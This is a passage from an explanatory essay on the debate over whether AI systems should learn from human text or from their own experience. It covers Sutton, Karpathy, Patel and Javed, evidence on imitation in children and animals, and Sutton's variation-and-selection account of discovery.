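"Always" is too strong. DeepMind's AlphaStar agents were far weaker without human games, and nobody has shown that AlphaProof could have succeeded without human proofs. The best evidence for Sutton's view is AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master, but the two programs differed in more than their use of human games. Karpathy adds that Go is a simple, closed world, and calls it "a harder version of tic tac toe". He wonders whether any single algorithm could learn from raw experience in a world as messy as ours.

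Patel borrows a comparison from Sutskever, who likened human text to fossil fuels. The supply of both is limited, but the world could not have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without fossil fuels. Patel expects that some future system will learn everything from scratch and outperform earlier systems, but thinks we may still need language models to get there.

The comparison also supports Sutton's worry about lock-in, because countries that had built power stations and cars around fossil fuels found it hard to change. Javed makes a similar point about AI companies. He expects a new approach to perform worse before it performs better, and he thinks a large lab with a product to sell can't accept that. This may be a good reason for somebody to work on the alternative now, but it is about what companies do, not what a text-trained network can learn.

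### Do animals and children imitate?

Sutton supports his argument by pointing to how children and animals learn. When Patel said that children start by imitating, Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone giving them examples, and that squirrels don't go to school. He added that psychology recognises basic processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none called imitation.

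His claim is right in a strict sense, because nobody can show a child which signals to send to its muscles. Javed points out that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out. Karpathy agrees that animals see demonstrations but never receive their own actions as training targets. The closest example he can think of is a parent who holds a child's hand and guides the spoon.

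Young songbirds can imitate a song without being shown the movements that produce it. A zebra finch memorises an adult's song in its first weeks, then finds the movements by trial and error over weeks of practice, until its own song sounds similar. Sutton allowed for something like this when he said that infants may want to make the same sounds as others, although they have no examples of the actions that produce them.

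In a looser sense, his claim is wrong, because psychologists have studied imitation for decades. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children aged three and four, and young chimpanzees, how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless steps. The chimpanzees copied all the steps when the box was opaque, but mostly left out the useless ones when it was transparent and they could see that those steps did nothing. The children copied the useless steps either way, which researchers call over-imitation. In 2007 Derek Lyons and colleagues found that children kept doing this even after the researchers had taught them to spot unnecessary steps and told them to leave these out.

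Over-imitation, which looks foolish with a puzzle box, makes sense when a learner can't tell which steps matter. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes people in the Amazon who spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Someone who skipped most of the work would still get food that tasted fine, and might not fall ill for years. That person would learn the wrong lesson from trial and error, because the reward for saving time comes long before the harm. When Patel raised another of Henrich's examples, the many steps of hunting and preparing a seal in the Arctic, Sutton said he agreed with Henrich, but that such learning was "a small thing" on top of prediction and trial and error.

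The evidence on young babies fits Sutton's view better. A famous 1977 experiment seemed to show that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. In 2016, researchers tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks and found no sign of this copying, since the babies were just as likely to stick out their tongues at other displays. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people aren't born able to imitate, but learn to as children by connecting what they see with what they do, for example when an adult copies them. If Heyes is right, imitation is real and important, but it depends on the basic kinds of learning that Sutton has in mind.

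Even squirrels may learn from one another. Biologists reported in 1980 that red squirrels learned to open hickory nuts more efficiently if they had watched an experienced squirrel do it. Watching may only have drawn their attention to the right part of the nut, so the result doesn't prove that they copied the movements.

Machines don't have to learn the way animals do, and Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that animal learning is a source of inspiration, not a constraint. Animals have no examples of the right muscle movements to learn from, because their bodies differ and no one can record the signals. A language model does have examples of the kind of output it has to produce, because it produces words and books are full of them. Animals' lack of such examples isn't evidence that using them does harm.

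The comparison with people may even favour starting from text. One of Sequoia Capital's interviewers said that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, yet only recent humans have built rockets, because they inherited what earlier people had learned. Javed agreed and said that agents should also learn about human culture as part of their experience. He added that someone like Einstein still had to build new concepts on what he inherited, and that current systems can't do this.

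### Zebras and ghosts

Animals don't start from nothing either. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of being born. If it twitched its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, it would not survive long enough to learn. Evolution has built much of the skill into its brain. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because developers can't repeat evolution, but they can give a model a starting point by training it on internet text.

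Patel objected that the human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. The genome has about three billion letters, which can hold at most six billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. That leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection. Patel concluded that evolution mostly provides a way of learning, whereas pretraining provides knowledge.

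Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a network both facts and the ability to notice a pattern in its context and continue it, which is a way of learning. He suspects that the facts do some harm, because models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to strip out much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core. His worry is close to Sutton's fear of human bias, but he would clean up the text-trained network rather than abandon it.

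Karpathy calls language models ghosts, imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents. He thinks further training might make them more like animals or might leave them permanently different. In his view, this difference doesn't make them failed animals, just as an aeroplane can fly without being like a bird.

If Sutton is right, the starting point matters less than either of them suggests. Every child has to learn about the world from scratch, but a digital agent can be copied. Once one agent has learned a great deal, its successors can begin where it left off, and Sutton expects this to be worth far more than learning from people. Only the first such agent would then need to start from human text, and everything its successors added could come from experience.

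### Discovery as variation and selection

In June 2026 Sutton gave a speech that brought him closer to his critics. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he described discovery as a process with three steps:

1. Variation: the system produces different possibilities.
2. Evaluation: it tests which of them are any good.
3. Selective retention: it keeps the good ones and builds on them.

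The psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed a similar account of creative thought in 1960. Sutton said that evolution, science, planning and reinforcement learning all work this way. He said ordinary generative models lack the second step, because they can produce something new but can't test whether it is worth keeping.

He then listed systems that do have a test and so are capable of "true creativity and true discovery". They included AlphaGo, AlphaZero, the racing program GT Sophy, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A program that Claude Code writes either runs and passes its tests or fails.

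This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning on a text-trained model is the wrong approach. Claude Code runs on a language model, and AlphaProof also began with human data. Sutton can still argue that a better approach exists, but by his own account the current one has already led to discovery. *The Decoder* notes that it is still unclear how far such systems can extend beyond games, programming and other tasks with a clear test.

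In Campbell's three steps, human text narrows the variation, so most discoveries take far less searching, but a few may be ruled out. Campbell called the variation blind because the thinker doesn't know in advance which ideas will work. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, with 100 possible moves at each one. A blind search has $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, sequences to try. If a model trained on human proofs narrows each choice to three plausible moves, only 59,049 sequences are left, and a computer can check them all. But if any step needs a move that people never consider, the narrowed search will fail however long it runs.

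*Evaluation* also has limits. Perone, who writes about machine learning, thinks automated discovery is getting good at exploring and combining existing concepts. He is less sure that it can change the concepts themselves, or the standards that define a discovery. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a new definition is worth having.

Language models are still weakest at retention. When Claude Code finds a good solution, it saves the program in a file, but its weights don't change. Sutton wants a system that carries out all three steps itself over long periods and keeps renewing its own structure as it learns.

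### How the positions have moved

In June 2025, Sutton predicted that people would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) still contrasted today's learning from human data with a more powerful future of learning from experience. A few months after his speech on discovery, he told Sequoia Capital that language models were "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and that skilled use of language was about 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. He didn't say how he arrived at the figure, which is best read as meaning that language is important but far from all of intelligence.

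In the same interview he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he seems hostile to prior knowledge only because everyone else neglects learning. Here he mostly gives up the claim that human text is a bad place to start, though he still thinks people who love human knowledge tend to neglect learning. He objects as strongly as before to models that stop learning.

Patel has also moved closer to Sutton's view. He now thinks Sutton has identified real gaps in language models, including how much data they need and how little they learn while being used. If language models reach human-level intelligence first, he expects the systems they then build to follow Sutton's vision.

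David Silver has taken the stronger position further. In a 2025 paper, he and Sutton envisioned agents that advance solely through action and feedback, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to build agents that learn from their own experience without relying on human data. Its work tests whether human text is a bad start more directly than Oak Lab's does, because Javed doesn't object to pretraining.

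The strongest evidence for learning without human text would be an agent that never learned from such text but outperformed a text-trained one, using the same amount of computation, at a task with no perfect simulator. If Javed is right that new methods do worse before they do better, a few years without such a result would be only weak evidence against them.
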